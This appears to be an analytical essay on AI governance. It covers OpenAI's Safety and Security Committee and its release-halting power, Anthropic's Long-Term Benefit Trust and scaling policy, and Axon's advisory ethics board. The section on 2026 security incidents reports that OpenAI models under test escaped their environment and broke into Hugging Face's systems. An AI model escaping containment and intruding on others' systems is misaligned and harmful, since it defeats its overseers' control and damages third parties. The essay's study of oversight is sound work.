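OpenAI's management decides whether to release a model, and that decision stands unless the Safety and Security Committee steps in. The committee has the final say when it does, because the California memorandum lets it halt a release that management has approved. The memorandum is later than the framework, and OpenAI can't cancel it alone. Press reports disagree about who has the final say, but each is right about part of the process. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives it to management, while Peters describes a committee that can delay a launch.

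It is unclear whether an "approval right" means that no model is released until the committee says yes, or that a model is released unless the committee says no. If the members are busy or badly informed, the first arrangement delays the launch, while the second lets it go ahead. Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial, quoted by Not For Private Gain, suggests something closer to the first, because he mentioned requests for more data "prior to final review". The unpublished contract would presumably settle the question.

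In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB-53 and the European Union's AI Act. According to Not For Private Gain, it omits both the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and has sufficient safeguards, and the promise to stop developing a model that reaches Critical. If that reading is right, a chief executive who bypassed the advisory group would break company policy without necessarily breaking the framework enforceable under SB-53. OpenAI presents the new framework as complementary to its older one, which covers practices that go beyond the law.

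### An invented dispute

Suppose OpenAI finishes a new model and plans to release it next Tuesday. Tests show that the model has reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, and the filter meant to block requests for help with attacks misses about one in twenty. On Monday the Safety Advisory Group recommends holding the model until engineers have fixed the filter. On Wednesday, six days before the launch, the chief executive decides that the misses are harmless and rejects the recommendation.

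The first difficulty is getting the news to the committee. Under the 2024 arrangements, senior managers brief it on the evaluations of major models, so the job of telling it falls to the chief executive who has just overruled the advisory group, or to people who work for him. They might give a fair account or present the filter as a solved problem. The chair also receives what the company's directors receive, but that helps only if somebody has told the directors. Neither the California memorandum nor the Delaware statement requires the advisory group to report a rejected recommendation to the committee, or sets a deadline for anyone else to do so.

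A short rule would solve most of this. Whenever the chief executive rejected the group's advice, the group would send its recommendation and his reasons to the committee the same day, and the release would wait until the committee replied.

Suppose Kolter hears about the dispute on Thursday. The committee could ask for more test results, which may be enough to delay the launch. It could also allow a limited release, for instance to security firms that OpenAI has vetted, or halt the release altogether. The chief executive can't argue that a delay would cost the company $200 million in sales, because the members are allowed to consider only the mission, but he could argue that a less careful competitor will take the lead if OpenAI waits, which would be bad for humanity. The rule against considering profit doesn't exclude that argument, and it may be hard to distinguish from an argument about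 profit.

If the other three members from 2024 still serve alongside Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, the committee has five members. Kolter and Christiano sit only on the foundation's board, while the other three would also be directors of the company. Under a simple majority, a halt would need the support of at least one of those three, but the public documents don't give the voting rule.

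If the chief executive released the model despite a halt, the company would break its commitments to the foundation and the state. California could go to court, the company's directors could dismiss him, and the foundation could replace the directors. These steps would probably take longer than six days. The directors would also be back in the position they faced in November 2023, although this time they would have a written order to cite and a state government that had relied on it.

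### What the committee has delayed

The best evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said it had twice "formally requested a delay of models", Lopatto and Field reported in their live coverage for The Verge. On many other occasions, he said, the committee's requests for information had ended up delaying a model. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said that nobody had pushed back.

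This was sworn testimony by the person best placed to know. But he didn't give the public any model names, dates or reasons, so there is no published case that an outsider can examine from start to finish. OpenAI announced several delays later that year:

| When | What OpenAI delayed or paused | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | Two or more unnamed models | The committee formally requested two delays, and its questions caused others |
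| Summer 2026 | Some training, for two weeks | New security controls after an incident in July |
| August 2026 | Development and release of Astra | Possible Critical cyber capabilities, for which the Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards |
| September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Security concerns among OpenAI's researchers |

The last three can't be the delays Kolter described, because they came after his testimony. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains the Astra delay. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. These delays are good evidence that OpenAI's staff and procedures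 can hold back a valuable product, but they don't show whether the committee would have done so if management had wanted to go ahead.

Kolter also used the word "requested", while the memorandum gives the committee power to "require". If the company agreed each time, the committee had no need to insist. The power may work so well that nobody resists it, but it is equally possible that the committee has asked only for delays that management could accept.

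### The security incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier and judged that they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about earlier containment failures or had any part in the decisions that led to the incident.

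The committee's clearest power is to halt a release, but in this incident the models did their damage during testing, when there was no release to halt. The committee also oversees development, and its approval right may extend to how the company runs tests, but under the memorandum the strongest measure it can require is halting a release. A committee that first examines a model shortly before launch will be too late to prevent this kind of accident.

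OpenAI paused training for two weeks and introduced more monitoring of models during training and testing, which it expected to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some of that work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. The company was still working on a framework for this. If the framework lets the committee reject the documentation, the committee will be able to stop a model much earlier in its development.

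On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

For a Critical model, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the April 2025 version doesn't specify any. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August without having updated the framework, and was improvising safeguards. OpenAI had slowed its work and announced new protections, and it could reasonably reply that announcing them publicly counts as specifying them. An oversight committee exists to rule on such disagreements about what a policy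 requires. If OpenAI's committee did rule on this one, outsiders could have learned from a published sentence or two whether the framework still binds the company.

### Where the committee gets its information

Kolter testified that about 200 company employees work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the people and resources that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is necessary if the two disagree. If the committee is short of staff, it may be because the foundation has not asked for any.

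Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a possible reason at the trial when he described the company as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the foundation as a "grantmaking organization". That fairly describes the daily work, but the agreements with the states also make the foundation responsible for checking the company's safety decisions. It can't do this well if it thinks of itself mainly as a grantmaker.

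Changes among the safety staff therefore matter to the committee. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among senior people in other teams. OpenAI denied this to The Next Web, which quoted a spokesperson in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report, and The Next Web admitted that it should have sought comment before publishing its own.

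The two sides agree that separate people now lead the work on each risk, but disagree about whether a single team still exists. For the committee, the label matters less than whether somebody combines the separate findings before a release. By OpenAI's account, Jain is the natural person to do so. That gives the committee one obvious person to question, but also makes it dependent on one executive's summary of three fields.

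Christiano's appointment helped with the shortage of independent expertise. Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board and the committee on 9 September. He sits on the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Before he joined, every director of the foundation except Kolter was also a director of the company, so the appointment gave the foundation the second separate director it needed by late October. (The California text actually asks for a "current" director, which read strictly would exclude a newcomer. The Delaware text has no such word, and it is hard to imagine anyone suing over it.)

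In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but stressed that these were rough subjective estimates. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices. A member with those views is unlikely to approve a release just to avoid disagreement, though he has only one vote.

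In October, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about new model designs to The Information and say they believe their contacts with outside safety groups were part of their jobs. They add that the rules for such contacts were still developing during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter alone can't establish why OpenAI dismissed them.

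The letter's more general claim is easier to assess. Korbak and colleagues argue that the dismissals left remaining employees afraid to speak openly and unsure what they were allowed to share. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, such fear would be a problem for the committee, because its part-time members need to hear about trouble from the people who see it first. The letter asks OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside groups, to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to honour Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.

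In November, OpenAI acted on its promise about evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside. The programme has procedures for conflicts of interest and disputes. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what the company had promised, and described the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Even restricted assessors could be valuable to the committee if they reported to it directly, because it would no longer have to rely on management for every technical judgement.

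### A real power that outsiders can't see

When the attorneys general announced their agreements, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony seven months later weakened that argument considerably, because the committee had formally asked for two delays and obtained them. Even Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI on many other points, rated the company compliant on the committee's power to halt releases.

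The remaining doubts are mostly about independence and transparency. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreements protect the mission better than earlier proposals did. But she said that because so many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She also noted that companies don't have to publish much about how they govern themselves. OpenAI did not answer when CalMatters asked for details of how the foundation would stay independent.

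On balance, the evidence suggests that the committee's power exists and has worked when management was willing to go along with it. There is no public evidence either way about a case in which management wasn't willing. OpenAI could close that gap without revealing a security flaw or a trade secret by publishing the number of models the committee reviewed each year, how many it delayed and for how long, and a one-line reason for each. Not For Private Gain calls for the company to include such information in the annual public report on its mission that the memorandum requires. Christiano himself wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that the committee's work doesn't yet meet.

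The two formal delays became public through a competitor's lawsuit, which also reflects a little poorly on the governance arrangements. California's attorney general can see more than the public. The memorandum gives his office the contract on the committee's approval right, quarterly meetings with senior company managers, and meetings twice a year with members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee. It doesn't provide for regular meetings with the Safety and Security Committee.

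## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, another signatory of the White House accord, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that chooses most of the company's directors. With one exception, the Trust leaves decisions about AI systems to others, and Anthropic has no counterpart to the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. If the trustees think the company is taking reckless risks, their main remedy is to replace directors.

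### Why Anthropic added a trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like OpenAI's commercial business. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted more than the legal form of a public benefit corporation, which allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Shareholders ordinarily elect the board of such a company, so they could replace a director who gave up revenue for safety with one who wouldn't. The trust gives part of that vote to people who don't profit when the share price rises.

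The design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust calls for five trustees with no financial stake in the company. It is legally a "purpose trust", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Such a trust exists to pursue an aim, so it has no beneficiaries who could sue a trustee for neglecting their interests, as they could in an ordinary trust. At first the trustees could elect one of the board's five directors, and that number was due to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. They now control four of the board's seven seats.

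### Who elects the directors

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, amended it in November, and went public on 19 November. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the votes among five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the other directors |
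| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost nothing |

Outside investors therefore can't elect any director against the founders' wishes, even if they all vote the same way. As a result, the trust, which Anthropic designed to protect directors from shareholders who care only about profit, has mainly been a check on the founders since the listing. Two of the founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, sit on the board, and she chairs it.

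Nasdaq's rules won't provide much of a check either. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company," which exempts it from the usual requirement that most directors be independent. The trust's majority also depends on the trustees filling their board seats. If they left two of the four empty, the three directors elected by the founders would outnumber the two elected by the trustees.

Under the rules Anthropic announced in 2023, trustees served one-year terms and elected their own successors, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A similar power seems to remain after the listing. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. Stokel-Walker notes that any change to the structure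 would take substantial agreement among several parties.

### The route of a safety decision

The trust's role in everyday safety decisions comes from a separate document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months on its released models and some that it uses only internally. The company's specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and other employees criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and make the "ultimate determination" about any development or release that follows from it. The board and the trust receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism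 only afterwards.

In an ordinary case, neither body approves anything. A risk report doesn't accompany every release, so customers may be using a model for months before the trustees read a full report that covers it. In the meantime, the trustees get regular briefings on subjects including training and capability test results.

The exception concerns what the policy calls marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what rival models already pose. In earlier versions, including the one that earned Anthropic the top governance score in Stelling and colleagues' study, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, reasoning that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The new version allows the argument that a model is dangerous but adds little marginal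 risk. When that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

This is a real veto, and it applies where a company is most likely to talk itself into going ahead. Unfortunately, it depends on a vague test, whether the argument played a "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. One of the two people who want to proceed would therefore probably decide whether anyone else gets a vote.

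Anthropic revised the policy in April 2026 to also let the trust demand an external review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers. The table shows how the policy now divides the work.

| Matter | Management | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk report | Writes and approves it | Receives it afterwards | Receives it afterwards |
| Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Writes and approves it | Must also approve | Must also approve |
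| Choice of external reviewers | Selects them | Gives advice | Must approve |
| Staff reports of non-compliance | Receives and investigates them | Gets quarterly updates, and prompt notice of serious confirmed cases | No stated role |
| Changes to the policy | Proposes them | Approves them | Gives advice |

The last row means the board could take away the trust's new powers after only consulting it. But the trustees can remove most of the directors, and the risk of removal probably protects those powers better than another clause would.

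The row on staff reports is harder to defend, because the policy doesn't send any of these reports to the trustees, who would have good reason to want them when deciding which directors to keep. Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and they can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't work for that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients. The policy has no equivalent rule for a complaint about the chief executive, who is also a board member. In the policy, Anthropic also promises protection from retaliation and bars non-disparagement agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

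At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted risk report, so many people could object if the public version were misleading. Until July, everyone with regular clearance received it. Anthropic then restricted access because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

There is some evidence that Anthropic checks its own compliance. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These are small lapses, and a company might be less forthcoming about a large one. The current policy adds an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

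### The August risk report

The reporting route has produced at least one document that outsiders could check. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers several subjects, including misalignment and automated AI research. METR reviewed the section on automated research, using a private version of the report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

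METR published this on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the AI research threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The timing doesn't prove that the review changed anyone's mind. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that an earlier amendment to the prospectus had already warned that Anthropic might "imminently" meet the threshold, and that the company based its finding on what it expected from future models.

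That basis leaves it unclear whether the policy requires an external review. Anthropic must obtain one when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. But in a document dated the day before the announcement, Anthropic said it didn't think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed it. The company has therefore declared the threshold met without naming a model that the requirement would cover. The trustees could settle the matter by requesting a review of the next report, due by February 2027.

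Such a review would still usually come after management has made its decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The policy mentions that Anthropic may later require reviewers to finish before the board and the trust consider the report, which would make the trust's veto over marginal-risk cases much better informed.

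### The training delay of November 2026

Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first major stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, against theft. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if necessary.

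It isn't clear who made the decision. Amodei's explanation begins "We recently decided", and the paragraph reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) mentions neither the board nor the trust. Lotz's report doesn't mention them either. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development plans after a risk assessment. They most likely made this decision too, but that is an inference from the usual procedure.

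The policy didn't require management to ask anyone before holding the model back, because the trust's veto covers only decisions to go ahead. The delay also seems to have been voluntary. The policy requires Anthropic to delay if it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, or if competitors with such models have all shown strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Amodei didn't invoke either condition, and wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

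The trustees may well have known about the delay in advance, because their briefings cover model training. The directors of a company that had just gone public would also expect to hear that its next model would be late. Perhaps the directors chosen by the trust pushed for the delay, or perhaps management decided alone and told them later. Without knowing which happened, nobody can cite the delay as proof that the trust works. Chief executives seldom list who voted for what in their announcements, so the silence about the trust's role isn't evidence that it was idle.

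In October, Mowshowitz read the prospectus as showing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. About a month later the company announced that it had done so, though only for six weeks, which counts against his prediction. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would blow the whistle. That may be true, but the company's formal channel is for breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it might not cover a delay that the policy never required.

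Anthropic promised in its October roadmap to produce a separate policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The next decision of this kind may be easier to trace if the framework states who may postpone or restart a training run and whether the trust must agree.

### Whether choosing directors is enough

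The case for the trust depends on the chief executive anticipating the board's objections. He answers to the board, and most of the directors answer to trustees who don't profit from sales. If he expects four of the seven directors to object to a plan, he will probably change it before they see it. This influence extends to budgets, hiring, contracts and executive pay, which a committee that reviews releases might never examine. The trustees also don't need to understand every model, provided they can find directors who do.

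I would find the argument more convincing if it left more evidence behind.

If the trust can restrain management with a threat, it never has to carry the threat out, so outsiders can't tell whether management heeds the trust or ignores it. The public record of the trust's activity consists mostly of its appointments and its closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

Replacing directors is also slow. If a dangerous model were about to be released, the trustees would have to hear about it, agree to act, remove directors and find new ones, who would then have to meet. They wouldn't need to replace anyone if the four directors already in place shared their concern, because those four are a majority and can instruct the chief executive. However, someone would still have to bring the directors the case in time, because no step in the release process requires them to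 act. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such a release.

Frazier also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The same is true of any board, and the trustees' lack of a financial stake at least removes one temptation. It doesn't give them expertise, though, and Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The first trustees included Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's committee, was also one of the first trustees. Anthropic has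 since announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

Bernanke's experience is more useful for choosing directors and judging whether they are doing their job than for deciding whether a model adds only marginally to the risk of a catastrophe, which the trustees may now have to do. The trustees can order an external review, which partly makes up for the expertise they lack.

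The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thought could help preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. In 2023, nobody else had an obvious claim to make the selection. If trustees elect their successors, the founders' influence should fade with each appointment, although people who choose their own replacements often choose people like themselves. A separate formation committee, which Schuett and colleagues suggested, would have avoided some of the doubt about independence.

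The trust's independence matters most in a serious dispute with the founders, and employees could decide the outcome. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders need employees' support to overrule the trustees. That is a meaningful safeguard if staff are willing to side with the trust. Unlike Anthropic's employees, who would have a vote, OpenAI's had none in 2023, but they still helped bring back the chief executive whom the directors had dismissed.

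## Axon and West Midlands Police: committees that can only advise

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors who ignore them, but a purely advisory committee cannot. Two well-documented examples in policing are the AI Ethics Board of Axon, the American company that makes the Taser, and a committee that advises West Midlands Police in England. Axon's board is especially useful to study because nine of its members published an account of how the company consulted them for a year and then bypassed them.

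### The terms of Axon's board

Axon makes the Taser and is the largest American producer of body-worn cameras. Its AI Ethics Board first met on 26 April 2018, with a mission to provide "expert guidance" (Axon, 2018). The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) says the board's purpose was to advise on AI products, "not to formally approve particular products".

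By 2019 Axon's board had eleven members, including computer scientists, lawyers and police leaders. Axon chose the first members, but the board then suggested and ratified new ones. Each member could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some turned the meeting fee down or gave it to charity. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, to run meetings and help write the report. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

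The board also had written conditions for when Axon would consult it, which is unusual for an advisory body. In a set of operating principles, Axon promised to let the board discuss any new AI application or police technology that might carry "substantial ethical risks", and to hold a further discussion before launching any product that raised ethical concerns. Axon itself judged which products qualified, but the principles entitled members to details of the data, algorithms and safeguards. Employees with concerns could go to an Axon manager outside the AI team or to a designated board member.

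Members reported that Axon had always given them the information they asked for. At first, though, product briefings took up so much of each meeting that members had little time to talk to each other. In one case they learned about a product shortly before the meeting where they were supposed to discuss it. Axon responded by sending briefings in advance, often as short videos, and by fitting the meetings to its development schedule.

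In return, members signed non-disclosure agreements. They could criticise Axon in public, but had to keep a product confidential until the company announced it, or indefinitely if Axon never brought it to market. Outsiders would therefore never hear about some of the board's most successful advice, which persuaded Axon to drop ideas early.

The agreements were one reason most of the civil rights advocates Axon invited declined to join. On the day of the first meeting, about forty organisations wrote to the board that real-time face recognition on body cameras was "categorically unethical". They also argued that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities. The board conceded that its membership wasn't as diverse as it should be. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, signed the letter. Its surveillance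 litigation director, Jennifer Lynch, later joined the board and was among those who resigned in 2022.

### The 2019 advice on face recognition

The board's first report dealt mainly with face recognition. Members concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, and was less accurate for women, young people and people of colour. They said that, at a minimum, no one should deploy it until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across groups. They also wanted evidence of a real benefit, and said that no jurisdiction should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process.

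Axon agreed, and its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that it would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time" (quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*). Friedman said in a statement that the board applauded the company (Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras*).

But Smith's promise was narrower than the board's advice. The board had asked Axon not to proceed with developing face matching, either for cameras or for Axon Evidence, its system for storing police video. Smith promised only that Axon would not sell face matching on its cameras for the time being. Axon could therefore continue its research without breaking the promise, and it later did.

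The advice was also easy to follow. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product, and camera batteries in 2019 couldn't have supported continuous scanning through a whole shift. Still, a market leader had publicly turned down a feature that some of its customers wanted, and the board's report listed conditions that anyone could hold the company to.

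The board also influenced smaller decisions. Axon Citizen, which lets the public send evidence to the police, had a feature for submitting social media posts and web pages. Members worried about privacy, faked videos and over-policing, and Axon disconnected the feature, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. These cases show that Axon sometimes changed its plans after receiving advice it didn't have to follow.

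### The Taser drone

In 2021, Axon told the board that it was planning a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) reports that the board spent over a year on the proposal, known as ION. A subcommittee did research, questioned Axon's staff and drafted recommendations for the full board.

Members chose to consider only the use they found most persuasive. An ordinary Taser has a range of at most 25 feet, so an officer facing someone with a weapon may use a gun instead. A drone could carry the Taser close enough to avoid a shooting. The board designed a pilot programme around this case, with strict safeguards. For example, a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon each time, and police would need approval from legislators before using it at all. The board then voted on whether Axon should run the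 pilot, assuming it adopted every safeguard.

Eight members voted against and four in favour. The four thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities, given that American police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the past year. The majority doubted that the safeguards would work in ordinary police departments. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and officers fired from one often find work at another. A study found almost 1,100 previously fired officers working in Florida in any given year.

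The members knew that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they had specified the controls it would need if it did. They had also started on a public report, which Axon had agreed to.

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It talked of mounting them in school ceilings, where a remote operator could launch one and find the gunman through the school's cameras. The board had briefly mentioned schools as a possible use but had never evaluated that use. It had also warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance.

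Axon informed the board shortly before the announcement, and members objected strongly. "I begged Rick not to go public," Friedman told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

Board member Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning, and Smith then said on Sunday 5 June that Axon was "pausing work on this project", as reported in Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). The members published their statement on Monday.

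That document, Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), confirms the 8–4 vote and is signed by nine of the board's twelve members. (An Associated Press story from 2025 implies that eight resigned.) Since only eight had voted against the pilot, at least one of the nine must have supported it and resigned for a reason other than losing that vote. The statement says that members had accepted an advisory role and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but couldn't accept that Axon had rushed ahead with something much broader and bypassed its commitment to consult them.

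In *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, Balsamo reports Smith's reply that it was unfortunate members had left "before we heard or had a chance to address their technical questions". Axon had promised a discussion while it was still *considering* a new technology, and a warning just before a press announcement doesn't meet that promise, even though Axon could point out that it had only announced a plan and had launched nothing. Friedman asked why the company needed to "jump ahead like this".

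The pause didn't end Axon's interest in drones. By January 2023, according to Friedman and colleagues, Smith was reporting talks with teachers, policymakers and the public aimed at making armed drones more acceptable. Later that year, The Markup reported that Axon had bought a military drone manufacturer.

### The successor council and the return of face recognition

The old board disbanded soon after the resignations. Axon replaced it the same year with the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council evaluates "a limited number of early stage products per year". A November 2024 version of the page lists eight American and seven British members.

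The council answers the civil rights groups' letter better than the old board did in one respect, because two of its American members have been in prison and several others work with young people or families affected by violence. But it has fewer specialists in AI and surveillance law, and its remit is weaker. The old principles covered every new technology with substantial ethical risks, whereas Axon's description of the council includes no rule about which products it must see.

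Axon returned to face recognition on 2 December 2025, when it and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial on body cameras. About 50 officers wore cameras that compared faces with two watch lists, one of 6,341 people whom police had flagged as potentially dangerous and another of 724 people with serious warrants. Trained staff reviewed the matches later, and the officers did not see them, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and denied that it was a product launch, a description that keeps the trial just within his 2019 promise about commercialisation.

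Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that Axon had paused in 2019 because the technology wasn't ready, so it is reasonable to compare the trial with the conditions the board set at the time.

| The board's condition in 2019 | The position in Edmonton |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy, and equal performance across groups | Axon says accuracy has improved significantly, but that distance, lighting and angle can still affect darker-skinned people more. |
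| Evidence of a real benefit | The trial was partly meant to produce it. |
| An open, democratic process before adoption | The city's police commission reviewed the plan in September 2025 and had no objections. The public learned of the trial in December. |

Axon can fairly answer that a trial isn't adoption, and that measuring how well face recognition works on a cold street requires trying it there. Friedman agreed that "a pilot is a great idea", but told the Associated Press that this one lacked transparency and accountability, and that Axon should disclose its evaluations. Axon wouldn't name the company that supplied the face recognition model. In April 2026, Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* identified the supplier as Corsight, drawing on reporting by CBC News. The records behind that reporting also showed that a fault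 had stopped all matching for a week.

Edmonton's police also disagreed with Alberta's privacy commissioner about whether the commissioner could stop their trial. They submitted a privacy assessment on the day they announced the trial. The commissioner's office warned that it hadn't approved the project, and the police replied that they had to submit an assessment but didn't need permission. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) noted that the commissioner was still reviewing the trial in mid-April, though police had planned to finish it in December. The police commission expects a report before any further step.

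### West Midlands Police

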